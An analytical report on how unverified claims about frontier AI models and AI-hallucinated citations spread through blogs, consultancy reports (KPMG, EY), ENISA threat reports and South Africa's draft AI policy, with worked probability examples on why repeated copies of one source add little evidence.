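AIchemist Vaults' *Claude Mythos (model)* appears to be a case of this. The entry warns that there is "no external corroboration" for Mythos and that searches had found no Anthropic announcements or coverage by AI news outlets. The page's only date, in its web address, is 1 May 2026. If that date is right, Nolan's report had been public for five weeks and Anthropic's system card for more than three. The entry describes the Claude family as the closest real match and names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as the latest member at the time. When the Mythos draft leaked, Anthropic's best released model was Claude Opus 4.6.

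A language model whose training data ended in 2024 could easily make this mistake. The entry also has machine-readable fields and mentions an "enrichment date", which suggests an automated process. But nothing on the page confirms that AI wrote it, and a person using old notes could have made the same error.

More worryingly, the entry marks as "refuted externally" the claim that Mythos can find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) by itself. Anthropic had reported this ability in the system card and gave it as a reason for restricting access. Finding no evidence for a claim does not refute it, and a security official who trusted the entry could have dismissed a real warning.

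Sceptical writers made similar mistakes soon after the leak. On 28 March, AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* rightly questioned the parameter count and urged readers to look for a primary source. But it stated that Anthropic had said nothing publicly about any such model, two days after Fortune quoted the company's spokesperson. On 8 April, a review of "Mythos 5" by Build Fast with AI described the exact benchmark results as unconfirmed until Anthropic published official numbers, which Anthropic had done the day before.

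A statement that something does not exist, or that a company has not commented, needs a date and a note of where the writer looked. Primary sources can also change. On 8 April Anthropic corrected its system card, removing a quotation it had credited to Mythos Preview that had come from Opus 4.6. It also revised its account of an outside group's findings to match that group's latest report. An analyst who accurately quoted either passage from the first version would have repeated wrong or outdated information.

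### Results without their conditions

Even when a developer publishes a result, a summary can overstate it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts to find conclusions that the summaries had broadened. For example, "the treatment reduced pain in this group of patients" might become "the treatment reduces pain", which drops both the group and the past tense.

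Most of the models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked them to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is a little too strong because odds are not probabilities. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate.

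Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, but all ten date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. The study also used scientific papers and abstracts, not system cards. Still, the same kind of error is easy to find in writing about frontier models, whoever wrote it.

Gr4Ig, for example, almost certainly presents one set of hacking results for Mythos as two. It first reports that the model produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack software) for the JavaScript engine of the Firefox 147 browser, and gained a lesser degree of control in 29 further attempts. Further down, in a passage about Firefox 150, it gives success rates of 72.4% and 11.6%, as if from a later test on a larger set of flaws. Those rates match the earlier counts exactly, since 181 out of 250 attempts is 72.4% and 29 out of 250 is 11.6%.

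The briefing also describes 72.4% as the share of identified vulnerabilities that Mythos turned into exploits, but it is a share of attempts. The difference is large because, according to Anthropic, almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, which had already been patched. Without those two, the rate of full success was below 5%. The test environment imitated Firefox with some of its security features removed. A legislator who read only the 72.4% figure could conclude that Mythos can break into an ordinary browser through three out of every four flaws it finds, which the test did not show. Mythos still did far better than Opus 4.6, which produced two exploits in several hundred attempts.

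The opening of FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* similarly omits a caveat about the transparency index. It says the score "collapsed" from 58 points last year to 40 in 2026, a fall of 31%. The percentage is calculated correctly, but the scores are from 2024 and 2025, and the indicators changed between them.

### A joke in the form of a paper

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

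Within days, a reply appeared titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author, under the name "C. Opus", and Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, as second. The reply argued that the models had failed because they ran out of room to write their answers, not because they couldn't reason. It also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models had failed in Apple's tests had no solution. When asked for a short program that would generate the Hanoi moves, the models did well on sizes they had previously failed.

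The objection about the river-crossing puzzles was correct, because six or more pairs of travellers can't all cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. But the argument that the models lacked room to write out their answers was wrong. A tower of *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. At roughly ten tokens per move, the full list needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000 that Apple had allowed. The first version of the reply squared the number of moves, as though the model had to write out the whole list again after every move. At five tokens per move, that gives about 5.2 million tokens for ten disks. The models were failing at around that size with most of their token limit unused. The test that asked models to write a program is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard solution is in many textbooks and a model can reproduce it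 without being able to carry out the steps.

People shared the reply widely as a serious rebuttal, even though its author line had disclosed AI involvement from the beginning. Lawsen then explained in a blog post, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Its one sound objection appeared in the same format as the faulty calculation, so readers could tell which was right only by working through the puzzle rules and the arithmetic.

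## How an unverified claim gains authority through repetition

In *CodeFusion* (2023), Singh, Cambronero and colleagues at Microsoft described a small model that writes computer code and compared it with much larger ones. They gave ChatGPT's size as 20 billion parameters, a figure OpenAI had never published. They posted the paper on 26 October and withdrew it four days later, explaining that it contained "inappropriately sourced conjecture" about ChatGPT's size. They had no direct knowledge of the figure and had taken it from a single online article, which they did not cite.

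All of this could have happened without a language model. *CodeFusion* repeated the article's number without citing the article, so the number appeared to come from Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and readers could reasonably assume that its researchers knew the true figure. On the paper's page at Hugging Face, a site where people share models and discuss papers, one reader commented that "according to this paper, gpt3.5 has 20B parameters". Some people still believed the figure after the paper was withdrawn because they thought Microsoft was covering up a leak. The figure may be right, since neither the withdrawal notice nor OpenAI has given a different one.

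### From a guess to a committee paper

A longer chain, again involving the imaginary Quillon-3, begins in March, when a forum user writes, "I suspect it's really eight smaller models, going by how its speed varies." A blogger then uses a chatbot to write a post about the model and discloses this at the foot of the page. The post describes Quillon-3 as "reportedly built from eight smaller models" and omits the forum user's reasoning and the date of the comment.

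A consultancy then puts "eight-model design" in a comparison table, with a footnote to the blog. The consultants have no reason to copy the blogger's AI disclosure, and the claim now appears under a well-known logo. A legislative committee includes the table in a procurement paper and cites the consultancy, so the blog no longer appears in the references. An aide later asks an AI search tool how Quillon-3 works. The tool finds the committee paper on an official website, and the aide's next brief presents the design as the committee's finding. If the forum user now looked for confirmation, the most authoritative source they found would be the committee's paper.

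The claim passed from a forum to a blog, then to a consultancy, a committee, a search tool and finally a brief. If each of these five steps kept a claim and its caveats intact 90% of the time, all five would do so about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), and about two briefs in five would contain a distorted version. For 90% of claims to arrive intact, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

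The 90% figure is only an illustration, and real handovers aren't independent. A caveat in the first sentence is more likely to survive than one in a footnote. But lost caveats tend to stay lost, because a writer who has seen only the consultancy's table can't restore the "I suspect" that the blogger removed without going back to the forum post.

### Five copies of one source

By the end, a search for Quillon-3's design returns several documents that agree with each other. A likelihood ratio measures how much that agreement should count. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update on several pieces of evidence, multiply the starting odds by the ratio for each one:

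odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

where each ratio takes the earlier evidence as given.

Suppose a reader initially gives the eight-model claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An analyst with separate evidence would publish the claim with probability 60% if it were true and 20% if it were false, so one such report triples the odds to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. Five such reports, each with its own evidence, multiply the original odds by 3^5 = 243, which gives 243 to 4, or 98%.

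Now suppose one analyst published the claim and five others copied it without checking. They would have copied it whether or not it was true, so each copy has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3, and the chance that the claim is true is still 43%. A reader who treats the five copies as independent reports will be almost certain of a claim that is more likely false than true.

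Repetition by someone who does some checking adds a little evidence that a claim is true. If an editor would let through 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, a true claim is 1.5 times as likely to get through as a false one, and the editor's approval raises the chance that the claim is true from 43% to 53%. How much repetition should count therefore depends on how many of the people repeating the claim had some way of finding out that it was wrong.

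### The size of GPT-4

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 either. Fortune (2024) noted this and said reports ranged from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters. Harvard Magazine's *The case for maximizing AI models’ efficiency—not size*, which also appears on a Harvard Medical School website, says GPT-4 "contains an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters". That sentence gives no range and doesn't identify who made the estimate.

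The next sentence describes 1.8 trillion parameters as six times GPT-3's 175 billion, but the true ratio is a little over ten. Six would roughly fit a model of one trillion parameters, the bottom of Fortune's range, so the writer may have combined two rumours. The article also describes GPT-4 as 1,200 times the size of GPT-2, which is correct if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. An official who copied both comparisons would be using two different sizes for the same model.

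The research group Epoch AI handled uncertainty better when it estimated that the later GPT-4o had roughly 200 billion parameters, "likely between 100 and 400 billion". To calculate energy use, its researchers took the top of that range and described the choice as pessimistic. Citing only the 200 billion figure leaves out the fourfold difference between the low and high ends of the range.

The Harvard article is evidence that an unconfirmed model size reached a university's website. It is unclear whether such a figure has later appeared in testimony, a think-tank paper or a government document and, if so, whether it mattered.

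### The Cloud Security Alliance's note on Mythos

In 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, issued a series of research notes on frontier models, including one in April on how the US government might govern and use Claude Mythos. PDFs in the series have carried a notice that they were written with AI assistance and without official review, while the web page for the Mythos note names an institution as its author. A normal citation would include the institution's name but not the notice. The Alliance has acknowledged AI assistance in the documents that carry the notice, but AI involvement in the Mythos note is an inference from the rest of the series.

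The Alliance has also published a separate briefing on Mythos by named human authors. *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls that briefing "the leading expert report". A reader who remembers the praise could easily apply it to the notes as well.

Much of the note is accurate, including the main figures it reports from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It also made ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

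The note also includes the institute's caveats about the tests. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

But the note's summary describes the expert exercises as ones that "no prior model could complete". The institute said that no model could complete them before April 2025, a year before it published the Mythos results. Without the date, Mythos looks like the first model to solve any of them. The headline of BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* also omits the date, so a busy reader could miss it even though the article includes it.

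A figure that was correct when copied can become outdated, so its date matters. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos in May. That version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed, in three of ten. A committee paper that gave the April results in June without a date would have understated what the model could do.

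The note's most serious error is to misstate the government's position. It lists three conditions for federal use of Mythos as "requirements under active negotiation", citing CSO Online's *White House moves to give federal agencies access to Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026). The article attributes them to Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research. Shah said that agencies should keep the code they scan in an "air-gapped" environment (one with no connection to outside networks), and that nobody should use the data to retrain the model. Shah also suggested transparency requirements and human review of each bug fix. Nothing in the article indicates that the government and Anthropic were negotiating over any of this. The note therefore cites a real article for a claim the article doesn't make, and an official who believed it would mistake one analyst's opinion for the terms of a deal.

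It was not even clear that a formal process existed. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had emailed Cabinet departments about safeguards to put in place before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Barbaccia works at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run. But four days before the note's date, an OMB spokesperson said there was "no OMB policy process happening on this issue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies,’* (2026).

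The note names the Treasury and the Department of Energy as the primary candidates for access. Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* lists the Treasury among the departments that received the email, along with Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State. Energy isn't on the list, which may be incomplete. An official had cited Energy as an example of an interested department in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), which is some reason to mention it but doesn't make it a primary candidate.

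The note also leaves out a court ruling that CSO Online reports. On 26 March, a federal court in California temporarily blocked a measure against Anthropic on the civilian side of government, but the Pentagon's ban stayed in force. A reader who knew only about the Pentagon's ban could think civilian agencies faced the same obstacle.

The note was broadly right that the government was moving towards Mythos, and closer to events on this point than the OMB denial, but it was wrong about the terms. Axios had already reported that officials were negotiating access. By the end of April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and adopt Mythos. It is unknown whether any official document relies on the note.

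The likelihood ratios apply well to the news coverage behind the note. The Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* and the articles in Gizmodo and CSO Online all depend on Bloomberg's reading of Barbaccia's email. A footnote citing all three would look well supported but would have only one source for the email's contents. Nextgov/FCW saw the email and questioned OMB, so its report adds evidence. Tech Jack Solutions, a much smaller publisher, told readers that its brief was a "single-source development pending broader confirmation".

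### False references in the research literature

Researchers copy references as well as claims, and publication in a journal or at a conference gives both more authority. Zhao and colleagues estimated how far the share of false references in August 2025 exceeded the rate before ChatGPT. The excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, 0.27% among published papers in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, 0.39% on arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences.

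These references are spread thinly over many papers. The share of papers with at least one rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share in which at least half the references match nothing rose by 2 points on SSRN and by less than 0.2 points in the other collections. Spot checks can therefore easily miss these references. If one reference in a list of 50 is false, a reader who checks three at random will miss it 94% of the time.

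Journals and preprint servers remove few false references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't routinely audit bibliographies. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication. They found that 85.3% of the false references were still in the published versions, which now carried the name of a peer-reviewed journal.

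An audit of biomedical papers at Columbia University found false references in one paper in 277 in 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose tenfold but was still far below what Zhao and colleagues found. Even their smallest increase, 2 percentage points, would be one paper in 50. The two teams were probably counting different things, since Zhao and colleagues' figures are a statistical excess. Both found a steep rise, which is safer to quote than either level.

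AI research papers have the same problem. Goldman (2026) reports that GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found false citations in at least 53. Each of those papers had passed three or more reviewers, and the organisers had told reviewers to look out for hallucinations. GPTZero had earlier found 50 false citations in papers under review for ICLR, another leading AI conference, which has since hired the company to check submissions. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but this matters less here than in its guesses about who wrote a text, because anyone can look up a citation.

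The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the entry. That is a fair defence of the paper's results, but it doesn't help the next researcher who copies the reference, who will see only that it came from a NeurIPS paper.

### What a search brings back

Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. Someone who searches for a suspicious reference by title may therefore find an entry for it and conclude that the work exists.

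Their own method has the same weakness. If a title was missing from two large databases, they looked it up on Google Scholar and accepted it as real if several papers had cited it. False references that enough authors had copied would pass this test, so the estimate may leave out the most widespread ones.

Claims in policy papers are harder to check because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, these papers have nothing comparable to a citation index. A search tool has to rely on whatever pages mention the claim. Smith's *Claude Mythos Scores 73% on Expert CTF, Completes Full 32-Step Network Attack* is one such page. It is labeled "AI-Generated" and correctly reports the AI Security Institute's results, including the lack of defenders. It is also labeled "Corroborated", next to the names of a news site and a discussion forum, both of which were apparently repeating the institute's post. They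 confirm that the institute published the result, which a reader could see by opening the post, but they aren't evidence that the result is right.

The same text can also appear at more than one web address. EA Crux Project's *Cyberweapons* gives "14% of breaches now fully autonomous" as evidence that AI-driven attacks are increasing, and what seems to be a copy of the page repeats the figure at a second address. A tool that counted addresses would find two sources for the figure. Someone could exploit this by publishing a false claim in several places, though nothing about these two pages suggests that anyone did.

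A search for CSO Online's story on Mythos also returns *The National Security Reality Of The Trump Administration Granting Limited Access*, a page of unclear authorship on a Brazilian college's website. It treats an "air-gapped cloud solution" as something Anthropic and the government had already arranged. In CSO Online's story, Shah only recommended an air-gapped environment, though the page may draw on another source.

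## False sources in official and industry reports on AI and cybersecurity

The South African government, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the consultancies KPMG and EY have published reports on AI or cybersecurity that contain false references. Outsiders found the errors each time. None of these reports describes how a frontier model is built, though KPMG's comes closest because it makes dozens of claims about what AI systems do for named companies. Deloitte's health care report for a Canadian province (Fortune, 2025) and the US government's report on children's health had similar faults, but neither is about AI.

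### South Africa's draft AI policy

The draft set out how South Africa would govern AI. It proposed a national AI commission, an AI ethics board and an AI regulatory authority, according to the news site GMX. The government published the draft on 10 April 2026 and planned to take comments until 10 June. Few African countries have a national AI policy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) names Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among those that do.

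The draft runs to 86 pages and has 67 references, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site. Reporters at the news outlet News24 checked the references and found at least six that did not exist. Editors at *AI & Society*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy* told them that they had never published the articles cited from their journals. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three references and concluded that they were made up. He then gave the same three to an AI tool and got the answer that they were "not found in common academic databases", according to News24's article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

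The editors' replies are the best evidence because a journal has a complete record of what it has published. The AI tool's answer adds little evidence, since many real articles are missing from the common databases.

At least six of the 67 references (9%) are false, but News24 could not establish the exact number. DLA Piper says "at least 10%" of the academic references are false. Six would reach that share only if 60 or fewer of the 67 were academic. TechCentral reports that some of the cited journals don't exist either, while The Next Web describes the journals as real and only the articles as false.

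When News24 asked for proof that the articles existed, the department replied that it was reviewing the list and how any "minor referencing discrepancies" had arisen, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. On 25 April, the day News24's story appeared, the minister, Solly Malatsi, asked the department's director-general to investigate. The next day he withdrew the draft in a statement on X, which Fasken (2026), another law firm, reproduces. He described the problem as "not a mere technical issue" and conceded that the department had "failed to deliver on the standard" expected of it, as Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports. The legal withdrawal followed in a Government Gazette notice, which ITWeb dates to 12 June, two days after the comment period would have ended. By then the department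 had already started a rewrite.

At least one substantive passage, on the category of high-risk AI, relied on an invented law article, which Daily Maverick identified. The drafters could probably have cited real sources for the idea, since the EU's AI Act also has a high-risk category. It is unclear whether the plans for new institutions relied on false references.

### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a yearly survey of cyber threats for strategists and technical staff. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. *ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape* (Bakatsis, 2025), published a month later and written partly to support policy-making, covers 586 incidents against public administrations in 2024.

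Both reports draw mainly on public sources, so readers need working footnotes to check the reports' claims. ENISA's *Cyber Threats* page says that the yearly report cites researchers, blogs and news articles "to validate findings and statements".

Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, security researchers at Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, grew suspicious of the two reports partly because many passages seemed inconclusive. They clicked on the links, and many did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which summarises a Der Spiegel investigation. This was probably the yearly report, because a journalist who covered the story and posts as hatr gives the same percentage for dead links in that edition.

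Dead links are weak evidence of AI use, since websites often move or delete pages. The researchers found stronger evidence in a link to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group. The address contained "APT29", other companies' name for the group. Microsoft calls it Midnight Blizzard and has a published policy on such names, so it is unlikely to have used "APT29" in the address. A language model writing the address from memory could easily have used it.

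ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and blamed "human errors". It acknowledged using AI, which neither report had disclosed, but said it had done so only for "minor editorial revisions". According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, the agency said that the links had changed by accident during this editing and that the content was still valid.

ENISA's account is technically plausible. A model that tidies a paragraph usually writes the whole paragraph out again, including any web addresses, and can get some of them wrong. If that happened here, the analysts consulted real pages and the footnotes are corrupted citations. George goes too far in grouping ENISA's work with South Africa's policy as documents "built partly on research that did not exist", because the public evidence against ENISA is mostly links that don't open. Anyone with the October version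 could test ENISA's account by comparing its links with those in the revised version. If each new link differs only slightly from the old one and leads to a page that supports the same sentence, ENISA is probably right.

The log at the end of the agency's yearly report has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read "References edited". On 9 January 2026, the agency added a notice about "some broken links and typos" to the web page for the second report (ENISA, 2025). It did not mention AI or identify the changed footnotes in either place.

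The main statistics come from ENISA's own list of incidents, so 26 wrong footnotes would hardly affect them. For example, Bakatsis cites the yearly report's figure that 38.2% of incidents targeted public administration, which doesn't depend on any one link. Wrong footnotes matter more for claims taken from other sources. According to the yearly report's summary, AI-assisted phishing "reportedly" made up over 80% of the world's social engineering (attacks that work by deceiving people) by early 2025. ENISA's list covers threats to the EU, so readers have to rely on an outside source for this worldwide figure. The log is too brief to show whether that source's footnote was among those corrected.

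ENISA has since changed its rules. Under the AI policy it adopted in April (ENISA, 2026), staff may not have AI draft significant portions of a public document, and they may not copy AI output directly into one, even if they used the tool only for editing or translation. They must acknowledge any use of AI, and a person must check the references and footnotes before publication.

In the next yearly report, published in September, ENISA (2026) states that AI helped only to collect and process data, and that all references were accessible at the time of publication. Checking access would have caught the dead links of 2025, but not a working link to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it, so the policy's requirement for human checking matters more.

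### KPMG's report on agentic AI

KPMG released *Total Experience*, its report on agentic AI, in October 2025. Agentic AI refers to systems that carry out a task over several steps with little supervision, such as rebooking a passenger after a cancelled flight. The report presents the results of KPMG's yearly customer experience study, along with case studies of companies in many countries. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* describes the report's purpose as selling clients on AI.

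The AI-detection company GPTZero found the report through an automated search and tried to match each of its 45 citations to a real source. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* counts five accurate citations, 28 that point to a real source but have an altered title or other false details, and 12 that are too vague or flawed to settle. Of the five it counts as accurate, one has the wrong author and two have the wrong year.

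Of the 28 corrupted citations, GPTZero calls 16 hallucinations and is unsure about the other 12. As is normal for consultancies, KPMG's citations give little more than a title, publisher and year, so a paraphrased title alone can make a source untraceable.

GPTZero also compared the 33 sources it could identify with the claims they were supposed to support. Combining its two sets of verdicts shows how little one predicts the other:

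| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supports its claim, while six of the 16 worst ones do. Correcting every title and date would still have left 14 case studies that their sources don't support. The sample is small, and the verdicts depend on GPTZero having found the right source. At least one failure may be minor, since its footnote seems to have been placed two paragraphs too late.

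In a case study, KPMG claimed that the Swiss bank UBS had integrated agentic AI across its "investment advisory, risk management and compliance monitoring", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The footnote cites a real FinTech Magazine article by its correct title, but GPTZero found nothing in the article about agentic AI. That omission alone wouldn't prove the claim false, but UBS also disputed it. NHS Greater Manchester, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed KPMG's claims about them too. The organisations called the claims untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

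The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. All four organisations are among the 14 cases where GPTZero judged that the source did not support the claim. The newspaper may have contacted them for that reason, so their replies confirm those four judgements but not the other ten.

Many of the errors exaggerate what AI does. KPMG described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents for real-time analysis, but the closest source is about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up and doesn't mention agents. KPMG also claimed that the Japanese railway JR East uses agents to predict disruptions, and seems to cite a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI and came out years before such products were on sale. A source about the telecoms company KPN uses the word "agents" to refer to human employees.

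GPTZero suggests that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in each country and that the tool supplied them whether or not they existed. This would explain the pattern well. A rushed consultant with the same assignment might also have claimed more than the sources support, though probably not so uniformly.

Some errors had no footnote, so checking the bibliography would not have revealed them. KPMG described Sara, an assistant at the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that can change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot that Emirates introduced in 2023, and it can't change bookings. An official relying on KPMG's description would have been misled about what AI agents can already do for airline passengers.

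GPTZero is less convincing when it treats a gap between two KPMG statistics as suspicious. In KPMG's report, 55% of chief executives rank AI "as their top investment priority", while in another KPMG publication from the same month, 71% consider it "a top investment priority". Both figures could be right, because a chief executive can have several top priorities but only one that comes first. Several trade publications have repeated the 55% figure, and GPTZero found that ChatGPT and Gemini had cited the report too. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls such repetition "secondary hallucinations".

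The claim that KPMG used AI is still an inference. GPTZero argues that people don't consistently paraphrase titles or list a company as the author of an article someone else wrote. The software GPTZero sells also rated several case studies as likely AI-generated. KPMG has removed the report and is reviewing how it came to be published. In The Register's *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*, KPMG refers to its staff guidelines on AI use but neither confirms nor denies that anyone used AI for this report.

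The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, states as fact that AI generated the false citations and case studies in a KPMG report. GPTZero had only suspected this. The entry's summary is itself labelled "AI generated". The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views, but someone who cites "the OECD" for KPMG's use of AI will probably omit this warning.

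### EY Canada's report on loyalty schemes

EY Canada's *Points of Attack* (2025) is about fraud in loyalty schemes, such as airline points. EY's consultants used it to promote their cybersecurity services, and the firm's *Cybersecurity consulting* page offered it to retailers, warning that they "must act now to close security gaps". GPTZero tried to trace every citation in the report and concluded that most were hallucinated.

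The published error rates for EY's cybersecurity report measure different things. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* gives 16 of 27 citations as hallucinated, or 59%. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* gives more than 70%, but this includes broken and incorrect references. The subject line of the press release that Going Concern received had a third figure, "72% AI-generated", which seems to describe the report's text rather than the share of false citations.

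One of the report's main figures is also inconsistent. According to Information Age, EY valued the global market for loyalty points at $200 billion and put the unused share at 30% to 50%, so unused points would be worth $60 billion to $100 billion. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, EY elsewhere valued the unused points alone at $200 billion. A retailer who relied on the higher figure could have overestimated what thieves stood to gain by a factor of two or more. EY also cited a McKinsey report that doesn't exist.

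EY Canada withdrew the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. As with KPMG, AI use is inferred from the errors and from GPTZero's software.

### Why the error rates don't show how common the problem is

| Publisher | Errors found | Type of failure | Evidence of AI use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African government | At least 6 of 67 references (9%) | Fabricated citations | Admission that officials used ChatGPT in editing; origin of the false references unsettled | Draft withdrawn and rewrite begun |
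| ENISA | 26 of 492 footnotes (5%) in one of two reports | Dead links, probably corrupted citations | Admission of AI use in editing | Links corrected; new AI policy |
| KPMG | 28 of 45 citations altered (62%); another 12 unclear (27%) | Corrupted citations and misattributed claims | Inference | Report removed; internal review |
| EY Canada | 16 of 27 citations (59%) | Fabricated and faulty citations; inconsistent figures | Inference | Report withdrawn; internal review |

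The percentages come from different tests, so KPMG's 62% doesn't mean that its report was twelve times as unreliable as ENISA's. News24 checked whether articles existed, Dietrich and Springer found links that did not open, and GPTZero compared titles, authors and dates. The link test used on ENISA's report wouldn't work on KPMG's, which has no links in its citations. ENISA's error rate might rise if someone compared every detail of its other 466 footnotes with the sources.

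These cases also can't show what share of government or consultancy reports contain false references, because they aren't a random sample. Dietrich and Springer looked closely at ENISA's reports because something seemed wrong with them. GPTZero searches automatically for reports with false citations and publicises the ones it finds. Finding four bad reports would produce the same headlines whether it had searched 40 reports, a rate of 10%, or 4,000, a rate of 0.1%.

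A false claim with a correct citation to a real source is harder to find than a dead link or an invented title, and may go unnoticed unless someone reads the source or the company concerned objects. UBS could correct KPMG's account of the bank's systems, but a developer that keeps its model's design secret may prefer not to correct a false description of it.

To estimate the rate of false sources, researchers would need to draw a random sample of reports and run the same checks on all of them, including checking whether each source supports its claim. They would also need a baseline from before ChatGPT, like the one Zhao and colleagues used for research papers. The figures for research papers can't be assumed to apply to policy and consultancy reports, which have different authors and different checks before publication.

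## AI-drafted evidence in defence and intelligence work

Journalists, academics and GPTZero could find the errors in those four reports because anyone could download them. Few outsiders read defence assessments, and their readers often have to act on them quickly. The best-documented case of AI inventing evidence in an intelligence assessment comes from English policing. It concerns football supporters, not AI capabilities, but the official inquiries show in unusual detail how a false claim got past the people meant to check it.

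### From a web page to a commander

Suppose a defence staff has old computers that no longer receive security updates, and wants to know whether Quillon-3 could help someone break into them. Analysts start with open-source collection, gathering public news, research papers and websites. Their search tool picks up the AI-generated brief with the misattributed claim that Quillon-3 failed all of its hacking tests. One analyst condenses forty documents into two pages and writes, "Developer's tests found no hacking ability." A briefing officer reduces the two pages to a slide that reads "Quillon-3: low cyber threat", and the commander postpones replacing the computers. During collection, the analysts could have opened the system card with one click and seen that Quillon-3 passed two of the tests. By the time of the briefing, nobody in the room knows that the claim was attributed to the system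 card.

AI tools already help with collection and summarising. George says that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a tool the CIA built for open-source work, and that the CIA's chief technology officer has warned that current models still hallucinate. The public material may also get worse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise.

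Speed is much of AI's appeal. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Analysts could use the time they save to read sources, but they could also use it to produce more assessments.

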